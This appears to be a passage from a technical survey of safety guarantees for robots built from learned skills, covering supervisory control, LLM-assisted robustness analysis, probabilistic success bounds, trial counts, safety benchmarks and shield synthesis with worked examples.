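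There may be several of these, because two deviations can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose running UNLOAD on an empty tray makes the gripper hit the tray, and the designer forbids that collision. Adding this transition to the model changes nothing by itself, because the supervisor never permits UNLOAD on an empty tray. The false "loaded" report is also harmless alone. With both deviations, the supervisor permits UNLOAD after the false report and the gripper hits the tray.

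The difficulty is the number of sets of added transitions to check. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small manufacturing cell in which a machine puts finished parts into a buffer with room for one. The model has six states and three events, so there are $6 \times 3 \times 6 = 108$ conceivable transitions. Seven are already in the model, and the other 101 can be combined in $2^{101}$ ways, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. Most of these combinations are physically absurd, such as a machine that keeps producing parts without receiving any.

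Shih and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the transitions that could represent real faults. The prompt included the automata, the meaning of each state and event, the safety requirement and a description of the relevant physics. A program then checked every combination of the proposed transitions. For the manufacturing cell, GPT-5.2 proposed 18 transitions, giving 262,144 combinations. The supervisor tolerated a set of 15, including a fault in which the machine fails to load a part. It did not tolerate an unload that leaves the part in the buffer because, as on the tray, it treats the unload as successful and lets another part in, and the buffer overflows.

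Their second case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, some of them fatal. In this model, the plant is the operator, who chooses X-ray or electron mode, confirms the choice and fires the beam. The supervisor is the computer terminal, the turntable and the beam emitter. The X-ray beam may fire only when the turntable has placed a flattener in the beam's path. GPT-5.2 proposed nine deviations, and the machine tolerated a set of seven. It remained safe if the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly, but became unsafe if the operator selected electron mode by mistake and then chose again. Shih and colleagues identify this as the race condition behind the real accidents.

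The third case was the alternating-bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel and labels them alternately 0 and 1. Safety requires the labels of the received messages to alternate too. GPT-5.2 proposed 16 deviations, and the analysis found two largest tolerated sets, with eight transitions. They include the loss, duplication and corruption of messages, which the protocol was designed to withstand.

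The team repeated all three cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and judged by hand which proposals were physically feasible:

| Case | Conceivable transitions | GPT-5.2: proposed (feasible) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: proposed (feasible) | Feasible and proposed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cell | 108 | 18 (16) | 26 (14) | 13 |
| Therac-25 | 64 | 9 (6) | 21 (8) | 5 |
| Alternating-bit protocol | 2,048 | 16 (10) | 168 (60) | 5 |

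An infeasible proposal uses computing time and may raise a false alarm. Claude's 26 proposals for the manufacturing cell gave 67 million combinations, and the program didn't finish checking them within 24 hours.

An omission is more serious because the analysis covers only combinations of the proposed transitions. If the language model had left out the failed unload, the program would have found that the supervisor tolerated everything on the list. That result would have been misleading about the machine, even though it was correct for the listed transitions.

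The table shows that such omissions occurred. For the protocol, Claude found 60 feasible deviations and GPT found only five of them, so GPT missed at least 55. If the two models had found deviations independently, this overlap would suggest about 120 feasible deviations in total, and more if they tended to miss the same ones. Both models now have stronger successors, which may omit fewer. Shih and colleagues leave to future work how well a language model's list approximates the true set.

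Discrete robustness adds transitions between existing states, so it cannot represent a part on the floor unless the plant model already has a state for that. The study also checks only safety, so the false "loaded" report on the tray would count as tolerated even though it leaves the robot stuck.

### Designing for departures in advance

A designer can also build the supervisor to account for departures. *On Robust Supervisory Control of Metric Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns a distance to every pair of states and a disturbance strength to every state. When the supervisor permits a controllable event that should take the robot to a state $y$, the disturbance diverts the robot if the strength at $y$ exceeds the distance the robot has to travel. The robot then ends up in the worst alternative, the state farthest from $y$ among those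 that are reachable in one step and within the disturbance's range.

The supervisor tries to get as close as possible to a state in which the task is complete, and the disturbances try to keep it away. Let $F$ be the set of completed states, $\gamma$ the set of events that the supervisor permits, and $q_e$ the state that event $e$ leads to after any diversion. The closest distance that the supervisor can guarantee from $q$ satisfies

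$$V(q) = \min\Big\{\, d(q,F),\ \min_{\gamma}\,\max_{e \in \gamma} V(q_e) \Big\}.$$

The algorithm starts with $V(q) = d(q,F)$ and updates the values until they stop changing.

Liu and colleagues work through an example on paper in which a robot moves between eight rooms. It has to send the mail before making coffee, to avoid spilling coffee on the mail. The mail room and the coffee room are 2 units apart, but the disturbance at the coffee room has strength 3. When the robot sets out for the coffee room, it ends up back in the mail room, so it can't complete the task. They show that a supervisor can still guarantee that the robot comes within 2 units of a completed state. They then compute the best possible guarantee, but give it as a distance of 1 in one place and 0 in another.

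Their distance compares only rooms, not how much of the task is done. A completed task can end in the mail room, so a robot that has sent the mail but made no coffee is at distance zero when it stands there. The guarantee is also about getting near a goal, which may be useful even if the robot stops one room short. This doesn't translate well to safety, because an arm that only nearly avoids a person still hits them.

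A different approach uses records of past runs in place of a plant model. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* starts from a set $D$ of observed event sequences, a set $D_m$ of those that finished the task, and a set $D^-$ of sequences known to be impossible. Many different plants could have produced the same data, and the aim is a supervisor that works for all of them. Let $K$ contain the finished sequences that the designer accepts. If $K$ is nonempty, a nonblocking supervisor that enforces it on every such plant exists if and only if

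$$s\sigma \in \overline{K} \cup D^- \quad \text{for every } s \in \overline{K} \text{ and every uncontrollable event } \sigma.$$

After every permitted prefix, each uncontrollable event must therefore be permitted or known to be impossible. This is necessary because the data are also consistent with a plant that can do everything outside $D^-$, and the supervisor has to work for that plant too.

Meeting the condition requires a lot of prior knowledge, even in a small example. A navigating robot has two observed routes of three moves each and one kind of uncontrollable disturbance. The routes have seven prefixes between them, counting the empty one. After one of these prefixes, the disturbance is part of a permitted route, so the designer needs to know that it is impossible after the other six. If the data are insufficient, an algorithm finds the largest part of $K$ for which they suffice.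 In another example, it kept only one of three acceptable sequences.

For learned skills, the difference between "never observed" and "impossible" is a serious problem. A thousand runs of UNLOAD without a drop don't put "dropped" into $D^-$. Finite data also can't cover a skill that may miss any number of times, because every run that ends in a miss needs a longer run to show how the job continues. The designer has to add a limit on misses to $D^-$, such as the earlier assumption that UNLOAD never misses more than twice in a row, even though records of past runs cannot prove it.

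### Recovering during a run

If the designer can't foresee every departure, the robot can respond to them as they occur. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) starts from a specification that requires the robot to complete the task only if certain assumptions about the environment hold, such as "obstacles stay where they are". At each step, a monitor checks the state before, the active skill and the state after against these assumptions. If an assumption is violated, the system stops the skill and relaxes that assumption just enough to allow what happened. It then computes a new strategy from the current state. If none exists, it searches for new skills that would make the task possible, and a motion planner tries to implement them.

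They demonstrated this on a Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, which carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. Motion capture tracked the objects, and a person used a keyboard to indicate whether the cup was full. Three assumptions failed during one run:

- A stone appeared in the spot where the robot was about to put a block. After 16 seconds, the search found a skill that put the block where the stone had been.
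- The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to the assembly table, where empty cups were not allowed. The search took 10.7 seconds to find two movements that returned the cup to the loading table's side. (The search is partly random. Another attempt took 38 seconds but needed only one movement.)
- A cone blocked the robot's usual route in both directions. The search took 95 seconds and found three movements that avoided it.

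Relaxing the assumption took at most half a second each time, and computing the new strategy took at most 2.6 seconds. The robot continued its task after all three changes, but a single run is not enough to estimate a success rate.

This kind of recovery adds a missing transition to the model only after it has occurred, which is too late if the first occurrence causes harm. Meng and Kress-Gazit note that no new skill can help if the robot is already in a forbidden state, for example because an obstacle has moved into the region where it stands. In the tray example, the method might handle a dropped part if the model has a symbol for "part on the floor", but not two parts already stacked. The robot also has to stay safe while the search runs, which can be hard if it has to hold a full cup in a busy workspace for 95 seconds.

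### Building the missing skill

A suggested skill is useful only if the robot can perform it. In *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022) addressed this for repairs made before the robot starts. Their system modifies the skill and tests the result, a step their earlier method left to the user. If the test fails, the system forbids the symbolic transitions that caused the problem and searches again.

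They also gave the model more detail about what happens during a skill. A table-setting robot might carry a drink over a laptop, and a model that records only where the drink starts and ends would miss this. Their model lists the regions that a skill passes through, so the synthesis tool can reject such a route. The symbolic model can therefore represent some unsafe motion, but it can't distinguish safe from unsafe paths within a region.

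In one experiment, a Baxter robot had to move a block back and forth across a table without passing over a phone in the middle. Its left-to-right skill went over the phone. The system first suggested moving the block behind the phone and found a suitable path for the block, but the arm would have hit the robot's body along the way. The system ruled out that route and suggested going in front of the phone, which worked. In another experiment, a wheeled Jackal robot had to choose between two destinations depending on a person's input, but one of its skills could end at either. The system couldn't implement one of its first suggestions, so it made two versions of another skill, one for each destination.

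To test a modified skill, the system samples trajectories and checks how many meet the new constraints. It accepts the skill if more than 90% do and the robot can follow them. The synthesis tool then assumes the skill always meets the constraints, so condition 2 may fail in nearly one run out of ten. For a skill that barely passes, the chance of at least one departure from the model in ten independent runs is about 65%.

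## Guarantees as probabilities when skills sometimes fail

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's repair system plans as if a skill that passes just over 90% of its tests always works. A designer can instead include the skill's success rate in the model, which makes the plant a Markov decision process. In each state, the robot chooses to start one of the skills that the supervisor permits, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen skill.

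A supervisor for an automaton either keeps the robot out of forbidden states or doesn't. In a Markov decision process, the designer chooses an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and requires

$$\Pr(\text{the robot finishes without entering a forbidden state}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A probabilistic guarantee can allow for rare drops. When the guarantee had to be certain, no supervisor existed for the tray without a RECOVER skill, even if UNLOAD dropped a part only once in ten thousand attempts. Suppose UNLOAD ends with "unloaded" 94.99% of the time, "missed" 5% and "dropped" 0.01%. If the robot repeats UNLOAD after every miss, it eventually drops a given part with probability $0.0001/0.95$, or about 0.01%. It gets both parts through with probability 99.98%, which most designers would accept.

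The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the skill tends to repeat a bad grasp, the model needs extra states to record earlier failed attempts.

A limit on total risk can also leave the designer without a single best supervisor. Suppose the next part is equally likely to be metal or glass, and the designer allows a total risk of 1%. For either material, the fast version of LOAD has a 1.5% chance of a collision and the slow version has none. A supervisor may permit the fast version for metal parts only, or for glass parts only, at a risk of 0.75%. Permitting it for both would raise the risk to 1.5%, which is over the limit. Neither of these two acceptable supervisors permits everything the other does, so the designer has to choose between them.

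Control theorists added probabilities to supervisory control long before anyone used it to gate neural skills. Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018) survey this work in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*. They note that absolute safety and nonblocking need only the logical part of a probabilistic model, so researchers used the probabilities for other requirements. Lawford and Wonham, for example, let a supervisor permit an event at random with a chosen probability, which produces many more patterns of behaviour than fixed decisions can. Deng and colleagues extended this to supervisors that can't observe every event. They proved that such a supervisor exists if and only if probabilistic versions of controllability and observability both hold, and that a computer can check both conditions in polynomial time.

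These theories take the probability of each event as given. With learned skills, somebody has to measure it.

### A lower bound for a sequence of skills

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use measurements of individual skills to bound the probability that the whole task succeeds. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

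In the framework, a skill $c$ has an entry set $I_c$, an exit set $F_c$, a time limit $T_c$ and a policy. Its specification is a minimum success probability $p_c$ that has to hold from every starting state:

$$\Pr(\text{reach } F_c \text{ within } T_c \mid \text{start in } s) \ge p_c \quad\text{for every } s \in I_c.$$

A high-level model then treats each skill as one action. Each state in the model groups all physical states from which the same skills can start. Skill $c$ leads to its successor state with probability $p_c$ and to a single failure state with probability $1-p_c$. The model is "parametric" because the $p_c$ are unknowns that an optimiser can solve for.

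Let $\mu$ be a plan, meaning a rule for choosing the next skill in each state of the model. If every skill meets its specification, then

$$\Pr_{\text{robot}}(\text{goal} \mid \mu) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{goal} \mid \mu).$$

The proof works path by path through the model to the goal. Suppose a path uses three skills. The first reaches its exit set with probability at least $p_1$. The second can start from anywhere in that set, and its bound $p_2$ holds from there. The same is true of the third skill and its bound $p_3$, so the physical runs that match this path have a total probability of at least $p_1p_2p_3$. Different paths in the model correspond to different physical runs, so their bounds can be added.

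The theorem requires each exit set to lie entirely inside or entirely outside every entry set, which lets a supervisor decide from the outcome alone. It also requires a mechanism that stops a skill as soon as it reaches its exit set, which Rui and colleagues' household robot lacked. The run ends if a skill runs out of time, so the bound does not count successes from retries.

The guarantee doesn't need a separate assumption that skills fail independently. If poor light makes several skills fail together, the light is part of the physical state, and each skill has to meet its bound in poor light too, not just on average across good and poor light.

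Working backwards from the task, the optimiser searches for the smallest total of the $p_c$ for which some plan reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\delta$. Skills that the plan doesn't use get a requirement of zero and need no training. If a skill misses its target within its training budget, the optimiser caps $p_c$ at the measured success rate and solves the problem again, which may lead to a different route.

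### The labyrinth experiments

Neary and colleagues tested this in a simulated labyrinth, where an agent had to reach a goal with probability at least 0.95 without touching lava. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action had a 10% chance of resulting in one of the others instead. It had twelve possible skills, each for getting through one room.

The optimiser first chose the shortest route, which took four skills and passed through the lava rooms. Two of the skills needed success rates of about 97%, and the other two needed nearly 100%. One lava-room skill reached only 88% after 500,000 training steps, so the optimiser switched to a longer route around the lava that needed five other skills at about 99% each ($0.99^5 \approx 0.951$). These skills met their targets, and the system's success rate passed 0.95. During training, the model's predicted success rates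 stayed close to the measured ones.

In another version, the agent received only a 140-by-140-pixel image of its immediate surroundings. The lava-room skill reached 94%, and the model predicted 91% for the whole task. That was four points too low, so the optimiser again changed the route.

Training the skills in the first labyrinth took fewer than two million steps in total, compared with about 30 million for a single network that learned the whole task. The team cautions that the comparison is unfair because the single network had no information about the entry and exit sets.

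The experiments don't fully establish the theorem's main assumption. The team estimated each success rate from 300 runs with random starting states, which gives an average over the entry set. The theorem requires a bound that holds from every state in the set. A skill with a 99% average might always succeed from 99% of its entry set and always fail from the rest. If the previous skill always ended in that last 1%, the sequence would never succeed. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, especially in a third version with a rolling ball, where each entry set contains infinitely many positions and velocities.

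*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) uses a distribution of starting states instead of the worst case. In its grid of rooms, the agent's starting position in a room depends on the door it came through, so each door has its own distribution. Each skill must get the agent out through a given door while avoiding bad states. The training method produces a small model of each room together with the policy, and a limit on the model's error that holds with high probability. A planner then combines the rooms. The planner's skills reached a distant target among moving obstacles with high probability, close to the predicted rate, while a single network never learned to reach it. The drawback is that the starting distributions depend on the planner's route, so the team estimates them under a random planner.

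### How reliable each skill must be, and how many trials show it

For a sequence of $n$ skills to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, each skill must succeed with probability at least $(1-\delta)^{1/n}$ if all have the same requirement. For 95% overall success, three skills need about 98.3% each, and ten need about 99.5% each.

Showing that a skill is this reliable takes many trials. A skill that fails 0.5% of the time completes $N$ independent trials without a failure with probability $0.995^N$. To rule out such a skill with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, which takes 598 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 950. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned policies, uses the same reasoning with a looser target. It takes 45 trials without a failure to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

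If LOAD takes 20 seconds, 598 runs take more than three hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. Testing ten such skills takes 33 hours, and ten separate statements with 95% confidence still don't give 95% confidence that all ten are true. The simplest correction allows each statement a tenth of the 5% error, which raises the requirement to 1,058 trials per skill.

Testing the complete sequence takes far fewer runs than testing each skill separately. If the sequence runs 59 times without a failure, its success rate is above 95% with 95% confidence, and these runs also test the handovers between skills. But the result applies only to that sequence. Testing skills separately is worthwhile when a supervisor permits too many sequences to test them all.

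Robot experiments are usually far smaller than this. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, uses ten trials per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way for a policy with a success rate near 90%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is above 83.2%, using a two-sided 95% interval.

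### The tray's collision risk

The synthesis algorithm could use the tray's sensor only if it never reported a full tray as empty. With probabilities, the designer can calculate what an occasional mistake costs. Suppose UNLOAD misses 5% of the time, and the sensor wrongly reads "empty" after 2% of misses. The supervisor then permits LOAD on a full tray. If one cycle consists of loading a part, trying once to unload it and taking one reading, the risk per cycle is

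$$r = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001,$$

and the risk of at least one collision in $N$ cycles is $1-(1-r)^N$. This is about 10% over 100 cycles and 63% over 1,000.

The 2% has to be the sensor's error rate *after a miss*. A technician who tests the sensor separately will more likely measure its error rate over all full trays, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose one part in twenty is transparent, the gripper misses exactly these parts, and the sensor reads "empty" for half of them. Over all full trays the sensor is wrong 2.5% of the time, which looks much like the 2% above. After a miss, however, it is wrong half the time:

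| | Sensor wrong after a miss | Risk per cycle | Over 100 cycles | Over 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 2% | 0.1% | about 10% | 63% |
| Transparent parts cause both errors | 50% | 2.5% | about 92% | nearly 100% |

Retries make the shared cause more dangerous. The supervisor repeats UNLOAD until the sensor reads "empty". If the gripper can never pick up a transparent part, only a wrong reading can end this loop. If the sensor has an independent 50% chance of error at each reading, every transparent part will eventually lead to a collision.

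Current vision-language models would often do worse than the 2% sensor. In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks with one to ten pick-and-place steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 3.4% of unfinished steps to be finished, and GPT-6 Astra judged 13.6% to be finished. If these rates applied to the tray and the errors were unrelated, the risk over 100 cycles would be about 16% with Gemini and 49% with GPT-6 Astra. But Gemini recognised only 59% of the finished steps, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra, so a robot that relied on Gemini would often repeat work it had already done.

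### What makes a measured probability void

A skill's measured success rate applies to the starting states used in the test, and a preceding skill can leave the robot in different ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a simulated arm to grasp a wrench, fit it onto a nut and turn it. When each skill started from states that an expert controller had prepared, the three succeeded 98.4%, 92.2% and 99.2% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 90%, but the full task succeeded only 54.5% of the time.

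Retraining the grasping skill with reinforcement learning was part of the cause. It had raised the skill's own success rate from 87.1% to 98.4%, but many of the new grips held the wrench at an awkward angle. A network that predicted from an image whether the next skill would succeed gave the grips an average score of 0.64 before the retraining and 0.32 after it. The team then made the reward for each successful grasp or insertion proportional to the predicted chance that the next skill would succeed. The grasping skill's own success rate was slightly lower, at 95.7%, but success on the full task rose to 85.6%.

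So retraining one skill can invalidate its neighbour's success rate as well as its own. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) recommend dividing a system into components with contracts that state what each component guarantees and under what assumptions. After a change, engineers retest only the component that changed. On the wrench task, this would work only if the insertion skill's contract described the grips it can handle and the retrained grasping skill had to produce one of those grips.

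Contracts can also reduce the number of trials. In an emergency-braking example, Vin and colleagues take the median of three distance sensors. The makers guarantee that the radar is accurate when the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate when the air is clear. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate whatever the third sensor reads. The engineers can prove this case and test only the others.

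Trials can also be less informative than their number suggests. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated if they share equipment or operators, or if the robot runs continuously. If a technician runs UNLOAD 598 times in one afternoon, with one batch of parts and the same lighting, the results provide little evidence about how the skill performs with transparent parts or in evening light.

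### How often robots finish multi-step tasks in 2026

Robot policies in 2026 are still far from a 99.5% success rate per skill. The learned policies in *LADDER* completed 85.4% of simulated tasks with one pick-and-place step. If steps succeeded independently, the policies would complete about 73% of two-step tasks and 45% of five-step tasks. When they received the whole instruction at once, they actually completed 26.9% and 0%. On a physical WidowX arm, success fell from 66.7% for one-step tasks to 1.2% for tasks with several steps.

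Giving the policy one step at a time, and checking each result with a vision-language model, raised success to 58.4% for two-step tasks and 8.3% for five-step tasks. Better supervision alone could not have added much, because even with the correct plan and perfect outcome reports from the simulator, the policy completed only 11.1% of five-step tasks and 29.6% of all tasks. The best system, at 62% overall, used GPT-6 Astra to call ready-made movement commands instead of a learned movement policy, and it had exact depth measurements from the simulator.

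*TGPO* (2026), a method for training robot task planners, shows a similar gap between planning and execution. In a test that recombined known skills into ten new tasks, 90% of the plans passed a feasibility check, but the system completed only 36% of the tasks. The main cause of the gap was the neural policy that carried out the steps.

Success rates on physical robots vary with the task. In *Coarse-to-Control* (2026), the best method completed the first step of a cleanup task in 70% of runs, the first two in 55% and all three in 45%. *D²-VLA* (2026) averaged 71.25% on four long tasks, such as stacking cups in order, compared with 51.25% for π0.5, a widely used policy. The robot in *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) averaged a success rate of 82% per subtask. On tasks with three to five subtasks, it completed an average of 2.75 in a row.

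### Failing safely and causing harm

These success rates don't show what happened in the failed runs. The high-level model of Neary and colleagues has the same limitation, because it uses one failure state for both a robot that runs out of time and one that touches lava. A designer who cares about safety needs a separate probability of harm. Suppose each of ten skills fails at most 1% of the time and causes harm at most 0.01% of the time. The task may then fail in nearly 10% of runs, while the risk of harm is at most 0.1%. But showing with 95% confidence that a skill's harm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without harm, so tests alone will rarely establish it.

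Successful runs can also cause harm, so *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a simulated safety benchmark, sorts runs by both success and safety, which gives four cases.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often robot policies complete a task but act unsafely. It adds safety checks to two existing simulation benchmarks without changing the tasks or the policies. A run counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot pushes a bystander object more than 5 mm, or it tilts a carried object more than 15 degrees when the task doesn't require tilting. On tabletop tasks, fifteen policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In a simulated kitchen, 38–56% of successful runs were unsafe, depending on the policy.

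More capable policies were not much safer in the kitchen. Among five policies tested on the same runs, success ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe runs stayed between 49% and 52%. Across both benchmarks, 58% of failed runs broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones, so we can't assume that a robot that fails its task has failed safely.

The limits are stand-ins for harm, and a robot can break one harmlessly, for example by moving a salt shaker 6 mm. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, which may mean the rule is too strict for that task. Still, in a small test on a physical arm, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. Fan and colleagues reduced the problem by training π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, which raised its share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8% on average. Its success rate fell slightly,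 from 99.5% to 98.7%.

Ending a run early can reduce harm but leaves the task unfinished. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that has to find an apple. The original policy failed with a safety cost of 23. A version that checked only whether the next move was safe ended early, with a safety cost of 3. Their method, which also considers whether the robot can still finish, reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. They call a move a "safe dead end" if it passes the local check but leaves the policy no chance of finishing safely. This is a probabilistic form of blocking. Whether a move is a dead end depends on the policy, since another controller might still be able to finish.

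A supervisor that can interrupt a skill may still be too slow to prevent harm. In the tabletop runs that exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step, so the impact would be over before a supervisor could respond to a warning.

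## Shields that block or replace unsafe actions

A shield checks each command before the arm carries it out, which is necessary to prevent an impact that lasts only one control step. At every step, the shield either limits the actions the policy may choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Designers compute the shield in advance from a safety specification and a model of the surroundings, without analysing the policy.

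Shields come from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses them to enforce a few critical properties on designs too complex to verify in full. Its example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before green passes from one road to the other. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any forbidden output. Some earlier methods halted a faulty program or delayed its actions until they were shown to be safe. A traffic light can't stop or wait like that, and neither can a robot arm in mid-motion, which needs a command at every control step.

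When a shield corrects an unsafe output, a correct controller might have given any of several safe outputs instead. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller outputs green for both the farm road and the highway. The shield can turn only the highway red, or both roads. It outputs one of these options and tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. Bloem and colleagues allow the shield to deviate from the controller for at most $k$ steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs in that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer minimizes its corrections.

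### Solving a safety game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to agents that learn by trial and error. It treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. Each game state $g$ combines a state of the specification automaton with a state of a coarse model of the environment. In each round, the environment produces an observation $\ell$, the agent chooses an action $a$, and the game moves to the state $\delta(g,\ell,a)$. The agent wins if the game never leaves the set $F$ of safe states.

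The winning region contains the states from which the agent can always win. To find it, start with $W_0 = F$ and repeat

$$W_{j+1} = \{\, g \in W_j : \text{for every } \ell \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W_j \,\}$$

until the set stops changing. Each round deletes the states in which some observation leaves the agent without a good action. If $W$ is the final set, the shield permits $a$ exactly when $\delta(g,\ell,a) \in W$.

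Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. Within these limits, the agent can learn which water levels save the most energy, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

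They prove that the shield keeps the agent safe in any surroundings that fit the model, and that it blocks an action only when some such surroundings could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. But if the observations contradict the model, the game counts as won, so the shield permits every action from then on. The guarantee no longer holds by then, as is also true for a supervisor, but a designer may prefer to stop the robot instead.

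### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. With masking, the policy receives a list of safe actions and has to pick one. With replacement, the policy proposes an action, and the shield substitutes another if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy rank several actions, so the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one.

A shield that masks unsafe actions requires a policy that can accept a list of permitted actions. A shield that replaces unsafe actions also works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield, such as a pretrained robot network. If the shield replaces actions during training, the designer can either penalise the agent for the unsafe proposal or give it the reward the substitute earned. In both cases the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

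A shield's choice of substitute action can prevent the robot from making progress. If the shield replaces an unsafe reach with "wait", the policy may propose the same reach at every later step, leaving the robot waiting indefinitely.

Software can now handle much of the work of adding a shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library that computes shields and attaches them to standard training environments. The user's main remaining task is to supply a model of the surroundings. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for a family of small grid worlds, but there is no comparable ready-made model for a robot arm in a cluttered room.

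### How shields relate to supervisors

The game and the pruning algorithm for supervisors both work backwards from the forbidden states, deleting states from which the controller can't prevent harm. Raman and colleagues used a supervisor as a mask, removing forbidden actions before each choice.

Shield synthesis belongs to reactive synthesis, and Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, established a formal link between that field and supervisory control. Their result covers a single supervisor that observes every event. They first build the specification into the plant, so that only the nonblocking requirement remains. They prove that the best supervisor for this simpler problem needs only the plant's current state to make its decision. They then translate the problem into reactive synthesis, where a formula in temporal logic can express nonblocking:

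$$\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,m.$$

This means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to a marked state $m$.

The translation also has to require the *most permissive* solution, because supervisory control aims to restrict the system as little as possible, while reactive synthesis usually accepts any controller that meets the specification. Ehlers and colleagues describe a coffee machine with two recipes, one with one grinding step and two brewing steps, and one with two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor permits both grinding and brewing, so the machine can still follow either recipe. A controller that always makes the weaker coffee would also meet the specification, but it would rule out the other recipe.

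For some requirements, no finite controller is the most permissive. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger. Any finite controller that ensures this guarantees the first visit within some number of steps $b$. A controller that visits the charger every $b+1$ steps also meets the requirement, but the first controller doesn't permit that behaviour. Safety and nonblocking requirements do have a most permissive finite controller when the controller can observe every event. This helps explain why shields usually enforce only safety, since a shield is supposed to interfere as little as possible.

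*On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* extends the comparison to systems that run forever and identifies conditions under which methods from one field can solve problems from the other.

### Safe and stuck

A standard shield lacks the pruning step that deletes states from which the job can't finish. Suppose the tray robot has two unloading skills. FAST-UNLOAD sometimes drops the part on the floor, where no skill can pick it up. SLOW-UNLOAD sometimes misses but never drops the part. The robot can also wait. The designer forbids two parts on the tray but allows a part on the floor, because a dropped part harms nobody.

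A safety shield permits both FAST-UNLOAD and SLOW-UNLOAD. If FAST-UNLOAD drops a part, the robot can only wait, but waiting forever does not violate the specification. A supervisor permits only SLOW-UNLOAD, because the robot could not finish its task after a drop. A designer could turn the shield into a supervisor for individual actions by adding a step to its computation that prunes states from which the robot cannot finish.

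### Limiting the total risk

When outcomes have probabilities, a shield can permit actions with a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of a violation if the robot acts as safely as possible from $s'$ onwards. The shield permits an action if its risk is below a threshold. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

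Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the risk of a whole run under the same limit. If the threshold is 5% and the policy takes twenty actions that each have a 5% chance of an immediate collision, the chance of at least one collision is 64%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a risk budget for the entire run. They also allow for uncertainty about the probabilities by giving each action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions. With each action, the agent chooses how much budget $v(s')$ it will have in each possible next state. If its current budget is $y$, the shield permits the choice when

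$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \le y.$$

The average budget after the action must stay within the current budget, even under the worst distribution in the set. The agent must give each state at least as much budget as the shield's estimate of the unavoidable risk there. If the agent chooses at random among several actions, the limit applies to the average over its choices.

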